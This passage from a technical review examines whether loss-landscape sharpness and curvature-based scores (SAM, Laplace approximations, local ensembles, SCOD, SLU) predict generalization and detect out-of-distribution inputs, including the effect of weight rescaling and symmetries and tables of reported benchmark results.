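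This is good evidence that a network doesn't need a flat minimum to perform well, but weaker evidence that sharpness helps. The networks did not fit their training data equally well, and they may also have differed in confidence. For a class with predicted probability p, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's raw score is p(1 − p). Lowering p from 0.9999 to 0.98 makes the curvature almost 200 times larger. The ordinary network may have looked flat largely because it was extremely confident about images it had memorized.

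The pattern was also less consistent on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, weight decay made the minimum sharper and improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts.

### Shifted data and adversarial inputs

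Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. All but one had received further training on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best networks on ImageNet itself, and the sharper networks consistently made fewer errors on artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. Many researchers had expected flat networks to cope better with new conditions, because if a change in the data shifts the loss landscape slightly, the loss should rise less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

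The learning rate may again be the explanation. A higher rate during the further training led to flatter minima, but it also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its original data. Those features were more useful for the shifted images than features learned from ImageNet alone.

There is a theoretical case for flatness under some shifts. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) derive a bound in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* by dividing the possible inputs into cells. Leaving out an error term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the bound is

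loss on shifted data ≤ training loss + MD + 2ε

M is the largest possible loss. D is the sum of the differences between the shares of training data and shifted data in each cell. ε limits how much the loss can differ between a training example and another input in the same cell. Zou and colleagues prove that sharpness limits ε in networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and training changes only the output weights.

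A flat minimum can therefore help when the shifted data stay in cells that contain training examples. If all the shifted data fall in cells with no training examples, D is 2 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, however flat the minimum is. An OOD detector is most needed for inputs like these.

Walter and colleagues studied adversarial inputs, which are familiar inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. They derived a formula for sharpness in the last layer of a classifier:

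‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × Σ p(1 − p)

Here w denotes the last layer's weights, φ is the vector of features entering that layer, and the sum runs over the predicted class probabilities. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so the loss can be just as flat when the model is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

Their experiments tracked images through each step of an attack. Sharpness rose as an image approached the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero once the network became confident in the wrong class, even though the loss was high by then. Flatness protected the prediction against very small changes to the original image, but it could not be used to detect an attack that had already succeeded.

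Multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive number also changes sharpness without changing which class the network ranks first. Suppose two classes have raw scores that differ by 2. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the difference to 20 and makes the last-layer sharpness about 500,000 times smaller, even though ‖w‖² is a hundred times larger. The network makes the same errors as before but assigns higher probabilities to the classes it predicts.

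Walter and colleagues also used sharpness to calculate a guarantee of how far an input could change before its loss rose by a given amount. Opazo found that this guarantee wrongly left out the gradients of the individual examples and included only the curvature. At a minimum of the training loss, these gradients average to zero, but each of them can still be nonzero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best possible prediction gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, which is more than 210 times the increase the guarantee allows. Opazo then tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images, changing the features by up to 0.3% of their length. In every case, the loss rose by more than the curvature term predicted.

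### Training for flatness and the quality of confidence

Training for flatness might improve a network's uncertainty estimates even if sharpness is a poor guide to accuracy. This would not mean that flatness measures what the network has not learned, because a training method can make a network's confidence more reliable without anyone measuring the curvature for a new input.

Zhu and colleagues combined SAM with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points late in training. They reasoned that if small weight changes can't turn a correct prediction into an error, the model must score the correct class well above the others. Errors should then be easier to detect because the model is less confident in them.

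The results support using the method. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, calibration error fell from 0.038 to 0.005, while accuracy stayed at about 94.3%. The AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions by their confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and from 0.80 to 0.85 on corrupted versions of the test images. It is less certain why the method helps, because SAM can raise some measures of sharpness and weight averaging may help in other ways.

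Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the posterior. Where an ordinary posterior uses the training loss at each set of weights, theirs uses the highest training loss within a small radius of those weights, so it gives more probability to weights whose neighbors also fit the data.

They tested this change with several methods that average predictions over many sets of weights. Calibration usually improved, though it got slightly worse in a few comparisons. One ImageNet network's calibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.020. Their out-of-distribution test used corrupted CIFAR-10 images that still belonged to the ten familiar classes. It measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether the networks could detect unfamiliar objects.

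In the shop example, the modified posterior would be narrower across the valley but just as wide along its floor, because the highest loss within a given radius, like the ordinary loss, depends only on the sum of the two prices. The change would penalize errors in the sum more heavily but add no information about the difference between the prices.

Zhu and colleagues tested unfamiliar images, using six datasets. The table compares ordinary training with their combined method. In both cases the score is the highest softmax probability, which does not include the curvature of the loss.

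| Training data | Network | AUROC for errors: ordinary → flat | AUROC for OOD inputs: ordinary → flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 → 0.941 | 0.899 → 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.931 → 0.957 | 0.923 → 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.931 → 0.948 | 0.916 → 0.949 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.849 → 0.874 | 0.742 → 0.729 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.885 → 0.899 | 0.780 → 0.815 |
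| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.862 → 0.878 | 0.768 → 0.713 |

Error detection improved in all six comparisons, but OOD detection got worse for two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-100. When OOD detection used the energy score, which is computed from the raw class scores, instead of the softmax probability, flat training improved it for the CIFAR-100 ResNet and WideResNet. The DenseNet still did slightly worse, at 0.798 compared with 0.809 after ordinary training.

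## How rescaling weights changes measured sharpness

Multiplying a classifier's last layer by ten changes both the classifier's sharpness and its confidence. Other changes to the weights, however, alter a network's sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, concluded from this that most definitions of flatness cannot by themselves explain why some networks perform better than others on new data. Uncertainty scores use the same curvature, so they may have the same weakness, depending on the score.

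### One function at two levels of sharpness

Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two weights and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = w₁ × ReLU(w₂x)

Because a ReLU unit outputs either its input or zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If w₁ becomes ten times smaller and w₂ ten times larger, the network's output therefore stays the same. The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both output x when x is positive and zero when x is negative.

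Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, which both pairs of weights fit perfectly. As long as w₂ is positive, the training loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the trace of its Hessian at any minimum is w₁² + w₂². The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (0.1, 10). Only one direction is curved at each minimum, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. At (0.01, 100), the network still computes the same function, but both measures are about 10,000.

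Dinh and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks generally, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make the largest eigenvalue as large as you like without changing the function the network computes. So if one network performs better than another, the better one can be rescaled to be the sharper of the two. Ignoring a few large eigenvalues doesn't always solve this problem, because rescaling a deep network can enlarge nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues at once. The number of exceptions is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.

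Rescaling also changes sharpness measures based on a whole region around the weights. Within a radius of 0.1, the highest training loss is about 0.01 around (1, 1) but about 0.5 around (0.1, 10), where a step of 0.1 can set w₁ to zero and make the network's output zero.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in the opposite way, by making all minima equally flat. They called a minimum flat if it lies in a large connected region of nearly constant error. In the example, this region extends along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 without end. If the loss may rise by 0.005, the part of the region between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has an area of 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues could not find a comparable problem with one measure, which is based on the highest loss within a random subspace of the weights.

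The critique doesn't show that training produces such lopsided networks. With very small training steps, gradient descent on this example keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. Training that starts from two small positive weights therefore ends close to (1, 1). To reach (0.1, 10), it would have to start from weights whose squares already differed by 99.99. Sharpness can therefore still be informative when networks have the same architecture and similar initial weights, but the comparison is harder to defend otherwise.

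Changing the coordinates has a similar effect. If the fruit shop's network stores prices in cents instead of euros, every entry of the Hessian becomes 10,000 times smaller, and the trace falls from 2 to 0.0002. Dinh and colleagues add that measuring sensitivity to the input instead of the weights wouldn't avoid the problem, because people also choose the input's units and preprocessing.

### Flat directions that are not ignorance

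Rescaling creates flat directions that are unrelated to what a network has learned. Moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 leaves the prediction for every input unchanged, so the flatness there doesn't reflect a gap in the network's knowledge, unlike the flatness of the valley floor in the fruit shop example.

Each hidden ReLU unit has one such rescaling, so a layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 of these directions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and concludes that flat directions come partly from how the weights represent the function. Counting flat directions therefore overstates how much a network has left to learn.

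The prediction gradient has no component in these directions, as with the unused price of bananas. At (1, 1), the curve runs in the direction (1, −1), which is at right angles to (x, x), the gradient for a positive input x. Scores based on the prediction gradient therefore avoid part of the problem, but they still depend on the gradient's length, which rescaling changes.

### What happens to the error bar

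Without a prior, the Laplace variance of a prediction is gᵀH⁻¹g, and this quantity does not depend on the coordinates. Suppose we replace the weights w with new weights v, where w = Av for some invertible matrix A. By the chain rule, the prediction gradient becomes Aᵀg and the Hessian becomes AᵀHA. The variance in the new coordinates is

(Aᵀg)ᵀ(AᵀHA)⁻¹(Aᵀg) = gᵀAA⁻¹H⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹Aᵀg = gᵀH⁻¹g

Every A cancels, and the same holds for a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates, with A as the matrix of derivatives at the minimum. The formula requires H to have an inverse. H has no inverse in the ReLU example, but the gradient for a positive input lies entirely in the curved direction, so we can use that direction alone. At x = 2, the variance is then 4 for both pairs of weights.

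Adding a prior with the same variance in every direction breaks the invariance. With a prior precision of 1, the predictive variance at x = 2 is 4s/(s + 1), where s = w₁² + w₂². This gives 2.67 for the weights (1, 1) and 3.96 for (0.1, 10), so the error bars differ even though the function, training data and stated prior are the same.

This happens because the same spread in the weights produces different spreads in the predictions. At (0.1, 10), changing w₁ by 1 changes the prediction at x = 2 by 20. At (1, 1), the same change moves it by only 2. The prior therefore allows a much wider range of predictions at (0.1, 10). The share of the prior variance that remains after training changes even more, from 33% at (1, 1) to 1% at (0.1, 10). In the fruit shop, this share seemed closest to a measure of what the network had not learned.

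We could restore the invariance by changing the prior along with the weights, replacing aI with aAᵀA. At (0.1, 10), this gives a precision of 100 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂, and the variance is again 2.67. But we would first have to choose (1, 1) as the version with the equal prior. Weight decay in effect selects this version, because w₁² + w₂² is smallest on the curve when the two weights are equal. (At a strength of 1, it would also shrink both weights in this example to zero.) Setting the prior precision after training does not correct for rescaling in this way.

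The table compares several scores for x = 2. In the disagreement rows, "equal noise" has a standard deviation of 0.1 for every weight, and "proportional noise" has a standard deviation of 10% of each weight's size.

| Quantity | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 2 |
| Trace of the training loss Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace of the per-input curvature | 8 | 400.04 |
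| Disagreement, equal noise | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| Disagreement, proportional noise | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Laplace variance, no prior | 4 | 4 |
| Laplace variance, prior precision 1 | 2.67 | 3.96 |
| Share of prior variance remaining | 33% | 1% |

A detector only needs to rank inputs, so multiplying every score by the same number would do no harm, but rescaling part of a network can change the ranking. Suppose the shop also sells plums, its training baskets contain only apples, and the network stores each price as the product of two weights. All directions that affect the price of pears or plums are then flat. If both weights are 1 for both fruits, the reach into flat directions is 1.41 for one pear and 2.83 for two plums. Changing the pear's weights to 0.1 and 10 leaves its price the same but raises its reach to 10, so the pear now ranks above the plums.

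Laplace variance with an equal prior has the same problem. It starts at 2 for the pear and 8 for the plums, and rescaling raises the pear's variance to 100.01. The training loss has no curvature in these directions to offset the scale of the weights. Rescaling can therefore distort these scores most for predictions that the data do not constrain at all.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

One remedy, proposed by Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, is to multiply a layer's curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue or trace of its Hessian, by the sum of the layer's squared weights. Making a layer's weights ten times larger makes its Hessian 100 times smaller and its squared weights 100 times larger, so the product stays the same. In the ReLU example, the product is 1 for each layer at both (1, 1) and (0.1,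 10). Walter and colleagues' formula for last-layer sharpness has the same property, because it multiplies the squared weights by the squared features.

Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four ways of choosing the initial weights and four batch sizes, running each combination nine times. The trace version of their measure, computed for the last hidden layer, had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between training and test loss. When they then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, their measure didn't change, but the correlation for ordinary Hessian measures became very weak. This shows that the correction for rescaling works as intended. It is weaker evidence for the flat-minimum hypothesis, because adaptive sharpness also corrects for many rescalings and still failed to identify the better networks in Andriushchenko and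 colleagues' larger study.

Rescaling each neuron by its own factor can change the layer measure. For that case, Petzka and colleagues use wᵀHw, where w holds the weights of a single neuron and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those weights.

A similar adjustment can keep the error bar from changing when the weights are rescaled. If each weight's prior standard deviation equals the weight's absolute value, the variance at x = 2 is 2.67 for both (1, 1) and (0.1, 10). But a weight of exactly zero then has no spread, even if the data do not determine it. This also isn't strictly a prior, because it depends on the trained weights and therefore already uses the training data.

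Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, approach the problem through how we measure distance. The steepness of a surface depends on how we measure the length of a step, and most researchers use Euclidean length without saying so. This amounts to using a metric G equal to the identity matrix, but G has to change when the coordinates change. If a price change of 1 euro has length 1, a change of 100 cents must also have length 1, so the diagonal entries of G are 1/10,000 when prices are in cents.

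Kristiadi and colleagues therefore measure curvature with G⁻¹H instead of the Hessian H alone. In cents, this multiplies H by 10,000 and brings the shop's trace back to 2. The trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in any coordinates, as long as G transforms as a metric when the coordinates change.

Using G⁻¹H solves the problem of units but not that of rescaled ReLU weights, because the pairs (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are different points in the same coordinates. If G measures ordinary length, the trace of G⁻¹H is still 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave such symmetries to later work.

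The result also holds for any metric G, so invariance is no reason to prefer one metric over another. The Fisher matrix is a popular choice because ordinary software transforms it correctly. But if it has an inverse and equals the Hessian H, G⁻¹H is the identity matrix at every minimum, and all minima are equally sharp by this measure. In networks with more weights than the data can determine, the Fisher matrix has no inverse.

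Careless changes of coordinates can also distort the Bayesian evidence, which MacKay used to set the strength of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues rewrote a trained network using WeightNorm, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately. The network still computed the same function, but its log evidence, calculated in the usual way, fell from −212.7 to −227.1. Taken at face value, this would make the original version almost two million times better supported than its equivalent. The difference disappears if the calculation transforms the metric along with the weights.

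### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than ReLU networks. Their attention heads, which combine information from different words or parts of an image, compare these parts using the product of two matrices, the query and key matrices. If we multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix, the product stays the same, and so does the output. A second pair of matrices in each head has the same symmetry.

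If a head has 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix has 4,096 entries that can each vary separately, so the two pairs together give each head 8,192 flat directions. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has about 1.2 million flat directions, along which no prediction changes. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, report that for typical weights these symmetries act freely, meaning that every symmetry except the identity changes the weights.

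Adaptive sharpness accounts for the separate rescaling of individual weights but not for these matrix symmetries. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) says this might be why it failed to predict performance in transformers. The paper proposes geodesic sharpness, which treats all weights related by a symmetry as a single point. It then searches along geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in this curved space, for the largest rise in loss within a given distance. Geodesics are usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the paper approximates them. Keeping only the first-order term of the approximation gives adaptive sharpness again.

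They tested two versions of the measure, which define distance differently, on three groups of networks: 50 linear models like those in Andriushchenko and colleagues' study, the 72 CLIP models from that study, and 35 copies of BERT trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance. For the linear models, the gap is the test loss. A positive number means flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps.

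| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, version 1 | Geodesic, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Correcting for symmetries strengthened the correlation in every group, so the symmetries had been obscuring a real pattern. Among the BERT models, the flattest networks had the smallest gaps, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, but among the CLIP models, the sharpest did. Da Silva and colleagues were surprised by this and think it limits the use of their measure for prediction until someone can explain it. An engineer choosing between two transformers for a new task could measure which is sharper and still not know which to prefer.

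### Why sampling the weights can ruin the fit

Symmetries also help to explain why the linearized Laplace approximation fits much better than the sampled version, even though it makes one more approximation and so should be less accurate. Sampled Laplace runs the original network, but it often fits even the training data badly.

Roy and colleagues argue that the Gaussian has the wrong shape for the original network. In the ReLU example, the weights that fit the training data lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that touches this curve only at the trained weights. At (1, 1), with a prior precision of 1, a step of one standard deviation along the line leads to about (1.71, 0.29), where the prediction for the training example is 0.5 instead of 1. With a prior precision of 0.01, the standard deviation is 10, and one step gives a prediction of either 0 or −49,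 depending on the direction.

When the weights change by d, the linearized network's prediction changes by gᵀd. Since g is perpendicular to the line, a step of any length along the line leaves the prediction at 1. More generally, steps in the flat directions of the Fisher matrix don't change the linearized predictions on the training data. They can change the predictions for new inputs, so linearized Laplace can still have wide error bars for those inputs.

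A large network has many flat directions, and the sampled weights move in all of them at once. Roy and colleagues checked whether this matters by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed. More data makes some of the flat directions curved, and sampled Laplace did fit better as the data increased.

Linearizing doesn't solve the problem of the prior's scale. The variances of 2.67 and 3.96 for the two versions of the ReLU network were both computed with linearized Laplace. The method leaves out movement along the curve, but its error bars still depend on where along the curve training stopped.

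### Following the curve with a random walk

Roy and colleagues' method, Laplace diffusion, also avoids this dependence. It replaces the single draw from a Gaussian with a random walk. Each step recomputes the Fisher matrix at the current weights and moves randomly in the directions that change the training predictions, with smaller steps where the curvature is higher. The walk can then use the original network without linearizing it. Linearized Laplace corresponds to taking one step. In the ReLU example, the first step changes the training prediction by the same typical amount at (1, 1) and at (0.1, 10).

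Laplace diffusion leaves out the flat directions, which is surprising in a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the fruit shop, it would vary the sum of the two prices but never their difference, so the input (1, −1) would have an error bar of zero even though the data do not determine its cost. In a real network, the flat and curved directions change as the weights move, so the diffusion can still alter predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

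Roy and colleagues also describe a walk restricted to weights that give the same predictions on the training data. In the shop example, this is a walk along the valley floor. The variance of the predictions along the walk is zero for every training example, and positive for a new input if its prediction changes along the way. This version matches the idea of unlearned inputs much better, but their main experiments use Laplace diffusion.

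They tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with a network of 44,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10 with a network of 270,000 weights. All three methods used the same prior precision. The table shows the accuracy on familiar test images and the AUROC for some of the OOD datasets.

| Training data | Result | Sampled | Linearized | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
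| MNIST | AUROC, clothing | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.909 |
| MNIST | AUROC, EMNIST characters | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AUROC, digits | 0.495 | 0.625 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.687 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | 0.599 | 0.854 | 0.862 |

On the first two datasets, sampled Laplace was close to guessing, both at classifying familiar images and at detecting unfamiliar ones. It did better on CIFAR-10 only because Roy and colleagues chose a high prior precision there. A high precision keeps the sampled weights close to the trained ones but also removes most of the uncertainty the method is supposed to measure.

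Diffusion beat linearized Laplace in every row. Its gains in OOD detection were large on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but small on CIFAR-10, where the gain for house numbers was well within the variation between runs. Diffusion was also more accurate on familiar images, so part of its advantage in detection may come from a better fit. For comparison, the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although with a different network.

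The method is harder to use on large networks. The walk needs a new Fisher matrix at every step, which multiplies the running time by a constant factor. Engineers usually keep only the matrix's diagonal or a few blocks to make it manageable, but Roy and colleagues point out that these approximations break the invariance that motivated the method.

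## Scoring an input by its reach into flat directions

An input's reach into flat directions measures how much of its prediction gradient lies in directions where the training loss barely changes. In the fruit shop, only this measure singled out the basket whose cost the data did not determine.

Three detectors apply this idea to real networks. Their main difficulty is that a large network has millions of nearly flat directions, and no clear cutoff separates them from the rest.

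### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues named their method local ensembles because it estimates how much predictions would vary across a group of networks that lie close to the trained one and fit the training data about equally well. The method doesn't build these networks. It has three steps:

1. Find the m eigenvectors of the Hessian whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
2. Compute the prediction gradient for the new input and subtract its components along those m eigenvectors.
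3. Use the length of the remainder as the score.

If g is the gradient and the columns of U are the m eigenvectors, the score is ‖g − UUᵀg‖. A large network has few steep directions, so subtracting them is much easier than listing the flat ones. If the prediction changes linearly with the weights, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when equal random noise moves the weights in all the remaining directions.

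In the fruit shop example, the original training basket holds one apple and one pear, so the only steep direction raises both prices equally. A basket of two apples has the gradient (2, 0). Subtracting the gradient's component along the steep direction leaves (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The gradient for a basket of fifty apples and fifty pears lies entirely along the steep direction, so the same subtraction leaves zero.

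This works because m equals the number of curved directions, which is 1. If m were 0, the score would be the length of the whole gradient, which is 2 for the two apples and 71 for the fifty-fifty basket. The detector would flag the fifty-fifty basket even though the data determine its cost. If m were 2, both scores would be zero.

To find the eigenvectors, Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration, which is related to power iteration. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it by the Hessian. It then removes any overlap with the earlier vectors, scales the result to length 1 and repeats. After about m rounds, these vectors give a good approximation of the top m eigenvectors. The detector computes the eigenvectors once and reuses them for every new input.

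Memory is a bigger constraint than time. In one experiment, Madras and colleagues estimated 3,000 eigenvectors for a network with 1.37 million weights. Together, the eigenvectors contain 4.1 billion numbers, which take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each.

### Tests on known blind spots

If the method works, its score should be high on inputs where separately trained networks disagree. Madras and colleagues checked this on four small datasets of numerical measurements. For each dataset, they trained twenty networks that differed only in their random seed, then compared each test input's average score with the standard deviation of its twenty predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the age of abalones, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the data were much noisier. Averaging over twenty networks smooths the score, so a single network's score might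 follow the disagreement less closely.

In a second experiment on the same datasets, Madras and colleagues recreated the fruit shop's problem by adding input features that were weighted averages of two existing ones. The training data then couldn't determine how much of an effect belonged to the new feature and how much to the original two. In some test inputs the new feature was still the weighted average of the other two, while in others it had an ordinary value that didn't match them. Local ensembles separated the two groups better than three detectors that measured the distance to the nearest familiar example, and adding some noise to the features made little difference. This is good evidence for the idea because the researchers controlled what the training data couldn't determine.

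The results were much less consistent for photographs of faces. In the training set, two attributes always occurred together, so that, for example, all the men wore eyeglasses and none of the women did. The networks were wrong on 90% to 98% of new faces that broke this pattern, compared with 1% to 6% of those that followed it. A useful detector would flag the faces that broke the pattern.

Madras and colleagues tested two versions of their score, one using the gradient of the prediction and the other using the gradient of the loss. The loss depends on the correct label, so for the second version they computed a score for each possible label and kept the lowest. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of attributes.

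| Label and attribute | Softmax baseline | Nearest neighbor (pixels) | Local ensembles, loss | Local ensembles, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.738 | 0.561 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 0.677 | 0.550 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.461 | 0.521 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.433 | 0.547 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

The loss version did well only where the softmax baseline did. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the prediction gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Taking the lowest value over the labels makes that derivative largest when the network is undecided, so the loss version partly measures the network's confidence. Confidence alone reached 0.738, so the loss version's best result, 0.770, is weak evidence about flat directions. The prediction version leaves out the derivative and so avoids this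 overlap with confidence, and its results ranged from 0.364 to 0.582.

Madras and colleagues' method may have done worst on two tasks partly because training had not reached a minimum. They found relatively large negative eigenvalues in those tasks. Estimating more eigenvectors improved the results on the other two tasks but did not reliably help on these.

They also used the loss version to choose which images to label next. Starting with 20 labeled images of digits or clothing, they added the ten highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500 in each round. This gave lower error than random choice, even with only ten eigenvectors. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and the loss version again includes confidence.

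### A gradual cutoff

Sharma and colleagues' method, SCOD (sketching curvature for OOD detection), scores an input by the trace of the product of its Fisher matrix and the Laplace covariance, without sorting directions into flat and steep. With a prior variance of 1, this score equals the squared length of the input's gradient minus a fraction λ/(λ + c) of its squared component along each eigenvector of the average Fisher matrix. Here λ is the eigenvector's eigenvalue, and c is 1 divided by twice the number of training examples.

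With 5,000 examples, c is 0.0001. SCOD then subtracts 99% of the squared component along a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.01, 50% if the eigenvalue is 0.0001, and 1% if it is 0.000001. More data lowers c, so directions with less curvature also count as determined.

In practice, SCOD keeps only the k largest eigenvalues and treats the rest as zero. It therefore subtracts too little, so any error makes the score too high. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error for critical systems. But a detector ranks inputs by score, and if the scores of familiar inputs rise more than those of unfamiliar ones, the detector will miss more unfamiliar inputs.

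For a classifier, SCOD also weights the gradients by the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the weight is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when the network is 99% confident. The score therefore depends partly on the network's output uncertainty, although Sharma and colleagues say it doesn't use that uncertainty directly.

SCOD finds the eigenvectors in one pass over the training data. For each example, it computes the gradients of all the outputs, multiplies them by random matrices and adds the result to a running total, called a sketch. It then computes approximate eigenvectors from the sketch. The sketch needs as much memory as T copies of the weights, and for k eigenvectors, T is usually advised to be at least 6k + 4. For a network with 11 million weights and 30,000 training images, Sharma and colleagues could compute only seven eigenvectors, and the pass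 took less than half an hour.

### SCOD's results

SCOD is most useful for regression, where a network outputs a number without a probability, so there is no softmax baseline. The network with 11 million weights takes images from a camera on an aircraft's wing and estimates the aircraft's position and heading on the runway. Its training images came from a flight simulator set to clear mornings, and images from cloudy weather and later hours counted as unfamiliar. SCOD separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.842 for local ensembles. In a separate test on clear days only, SCOD was also very good at identifying the images on which the network made large errors.

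It also scored higher than local ensembles on two smaller regression tasks. Its AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.933, for a network trained on red wines and tested on white ones, and 0.909, compared with 0.677, for a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit.

Sharma and colleagues used a trained DenseNet with 7 million weights. They treated five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and scaled-down ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar. The baseline was the entropy of the softmax probabilities. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are true positives) against recall (the share of all positives that the detector catches).

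| Score | AUROC | AUPR | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.922 | 0.917 | 11 |
| SCOD, whole network | 0.908 | 0.864 | 141 |
| SCOD, late layers | 0.932 | 0.905 | 57 |
| Local ensembles | 0.919 | 0.881 | 152 |

SCOD beat the baseline's AUROC only when it used the last 15% of the layers. Even then, it gained 0.01 in AUROC, had a lower AUPR, and took five times as long per image. Someone who already has a good classifier has little reason to use it.

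Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers detect generic patterns, such as edges, that familiar and unfamiliar photographs share. Using fewer layers also leaves memory for more eigenvectors (30 instead of 12), so the table doesn't show which change helped. When they kept the sketch size constant, the best number of layers depended on the unfamiliar data. For reduced ImageNet photographs and for house numbers, it was more than just the last layer but fewer than all of them.

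For the five remaining CIFAR-10 classes, using only the last layer worked best. But the DenseNet had learned all ten classes, so this test measured whether SCOD could recognize classes missing from its own sketch, not classes the network had never learned.

### Storing more directions in less memory

Local ensembles and SCOD store each eigenvector in full, with one number for every weight. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) showed how to store a compressed version. Its method, SLU, computes almost the same score as local ensembles but uses the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues.

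The compression flips the signs of randomly chosen entries of a vector, applies a Fourier transform and keeps a random subset of the output. The transform spreads the information in each entry over the whole vector, so even a small sample approximately preserves lengths and angles. SCOD uses the same kind of random map to find its eigenvectors, but stores them at full length.

The compression also solves a problem with the Lanczos iteration. A low-memory version of the iteration keeps only the last three vectors, but rounding errors make it find the same eigenvectors repeatedly. The usual remedy is to store all the earlier vectors and remove any overlap at every step. SLU runs the low-memory version, compresses each vector as soon as it appears, and removes the overlaps among the compressed vectors at the end.

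For a ResNet with 272,378 weights, Miani and colleagues compressed each vector to 10,000 numbers and kept 81 vectors. That is 810,000 numbers in total, about three times the number of weights, compared with 22 million for the uncompressed vectors.

The compression introduces an error, which shrinks as the compressed vectors have more entries. Miani and colleagues' proof bounds this error as a percentage of the whole gradient's squared length, although they describe it as a small percentage of the score. The error could therefore exceed the score for familiar inputs, whose gradients may lie mostly in steep directions. If the true score is 5% of the squared length and the error is up to 10%, the computed score could be anywhere from −5% to 15%.

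All three methods also need the gradient of every output for each new input. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, that means 1,000 backward passes through the network, while the softmax baseline needs none.

### A posterior confined to the flat directions

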